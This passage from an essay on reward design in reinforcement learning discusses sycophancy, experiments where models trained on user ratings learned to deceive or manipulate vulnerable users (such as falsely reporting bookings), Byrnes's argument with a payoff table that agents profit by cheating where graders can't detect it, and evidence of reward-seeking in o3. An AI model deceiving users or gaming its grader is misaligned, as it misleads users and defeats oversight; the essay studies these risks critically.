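OpenAI began correcting the problem two days after the release, when it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Silver and Sutton describe this sort of correction, but the ratings didn't prompt it. The ratings had helped cause the problem, which people noticed by looking at the model's behaviour as a whole. The case therefore supports human oversight more than automatic adjustment based on user satisfaction.

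Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that most of these ratings were prejudged, since people gave them before acting on the model's answers. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study also rated a misleading chatbot highly until they learned what they had bought. Collecting the ratings later might have reduced the sycophancy, but someone who feels flattered may never discover a consequence that would change their rating.

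In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. In the booking task, for example, a model could learn to claim that a booking had succeeded when it hadn't.

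In one experiment, only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have about a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Average satisfaction would also look fine, so an outer process that relied on it would correct little.

The researchers also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the 2% result shows what training can produce but doesn't measure how often it happens to real people. Still, the models became manipulative because it earned better ratings, without any long-term plan to resist correction. This fits Byrnes's second premise without requiring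 the assumptions about very powerful agents.

### Graders that understand language

Byrnes's first premise depends partly on his view that people write reward functions in code. If the code counts a tracker's movements, putting the tracker in a paint shaker earns reward, whatever the programmer meant by "steps". But many rewards no longer work like this. A reader of Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) pointed out that developers of language models describe what they want in ordinary language, and another model interprets the description to produce the reward. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics work this way, and so does the model that scored SIMA 2's videos. A grader of this kind that saw the tracker in a paint shaker would recognize that nobody had walked.

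In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes replies that learned graders work for today's language models because the training only gently adjusts what the models learned from human text. An agent that had to learn everything from reward would need much stronger training, and would find and exploit whatever the grader overrates. DeepSeek's researchers ran into this problem with their reward models. But Shao and colleagues' proof-writing system succeeded, which shows that a learned grader can stay reliable through a lot of training when it can judge the quality of the work from the text alone.

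Byrnes makes another argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), which applies to graders of any kind. A grader can penalise only the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, and the grader can catch shortcuts on 95 of them. An honest result earns 1 point, a shortcut the grader misses earns 2, and a shortcut it catches loses 10.

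| Policy | Score with 95 tasks covered | Score with 99 tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Never take shortcuts | 100 | 100 |
| Always take shortcuts | −940 | −988 |
| Take shortcuts only where the grader can't catch them | 105 | 101 |

A better grader reduces the gain from selective cheating, but some gain remains until the grader covers every task. An agent that can't tell which tasks are covered should still be honest, because with 95 tasks covered, a shortcut on a random task loses 9.4 points on average. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that can identify the tasks its grader doesn't cover. Williams and colleagues' models learned to make a similar distinction among users, identifying the vulnerable 2%.

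One possible answer is to improve the grader as the agent improves, an idea Byrnes attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might stop an equally capable agent from drifting too far towards deception, but he still expects the agent to want to break rules whenever it can do so unseen. A company may be satisfied with good behaviour under supervision, while Byrnes wants agents that would behave well without it.

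Graders that understand language therefore weaken his first premise but don't refute it. They make an agent much less likely to earn reward for something the user obviously didn't mean. They help less when the agent can hide what it did, or when its effects are hard for anyone to judge. Grounded rewards can help with hidden effects by measuring more of the consequences, although the agent may be able to tamper with the measurements.

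In his later work, Byrnes looks for an alternative to what he calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. All the grounded signals that Silver and Sutton list are behaviorist in this sense. He thinks human kindness comes from rewards that also depend on what a person is thinking, so that someone can feel bad about a lie that nobody discovers. A developer might build a similar reward by examining an agent's internal activity, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do this well.

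*Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes's introduction to this work, also describes a dilemma about how closely an agent's desires should follow its reward. If they follow it too closely, the agent exploits every error in the reward. If training stops shaping its desires early, the agent may avoid those errors but generalise in unpredictable ways. This complicates Silver and Sutton's hope of correcting rewards continually, because each round of training that fixes one error also gives the agent another chance to learn the errors that remain.

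### Does varied training teach models to seek reward?

So far, "the agent maximises its reward" has described what training favours. The trained agent itself may or may not be trying to get reward. A robot that learned to fetch rakes because this earned points may just be disposed to fetch rakes, or it may be a reward-seeker, meaning that it works out what earns points in each situation and does that.

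In an essay on what it calls the behavioral selection model, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training will generally favour motives that lead to the behaviour that gets those motives selected. Several motives can meet this condition, which is why researchers disagree about whether powerful models will seek reward. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* says that signs of something like reward-seeking are starting to appear, and warns that similar motives may be at least as plausible.

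The two kinds of robot behave alike when the reward matches the task. To tell such agents apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI made the reward and the task conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose the behavior the grader rewarded more often.

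This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model from doing what people want towards doing what earns reward. It comes from a single run, and safety training, which the model lacked, might have reduced the effect. But it bears directly on the steering objection, because a model that puts its grader's criteria ahead of the user's wishes will follow the user only while doing so earns reward.

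In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for how traits spread during this training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments.

Suppose training consists of 1,000 rewarded attempts, divided equally among 10 tasks. A habit that helps with only one task can be strengthened 100 times, while the habit of working out what earns reward can be strengthened 1,000 times. If the attempts are divided among 500 tasks instead, the first number falls to two and the second stays the same.

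Silver and Sutton's assistant would have very varied rewards, since each user's goal could produce a different one. That variety should make the assistant steerable, but if van der Weij and colleagues are right, the assistant could also learn from it to pursue whatever its reward network scores highly. It would then be easy to correct in one respect, because changing the reward would change what it tried to do. But it would follow the user only indirectly, through the network, and it would have a reason to influence the network, as in Armstrong and colleagues' examples.

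Doing what the user asks is another strategy that works across many tasks, as long as the reward matches the request. Pyatkin and colleagues found that practising a wider variety of instructions helped models follow unfamiliar ones, so variety can also strengthen the habit of following instructions. Training can't distinguish this habit from reward-seeking while the reward matches the request, but when the reward favors something other than what the user asked for, a reward-seeking model gets more reward.

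Errors in the reward network could therefore do harm beyond the mistakes they cause directly. If the network rewards steps when the user wanted to feel less tired, the assistant learns to recommend too much walking. It also learns, to a small degree, to put the score ahead of the request, and it could carry that over to its work for other users. Correcting the weight on steps would fix the walking advice but might not undo that broader lesson.

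Developers could look for this by adapting Højmark and colleagues' test to the fitness assistant. They could teach successive versions that the reward network counts steps while the user wants more energy, then see which goal each version chose. If later versions chose steps more often, the developers would know that correcting individual rewards was not enough to keep the assistant working for the user.
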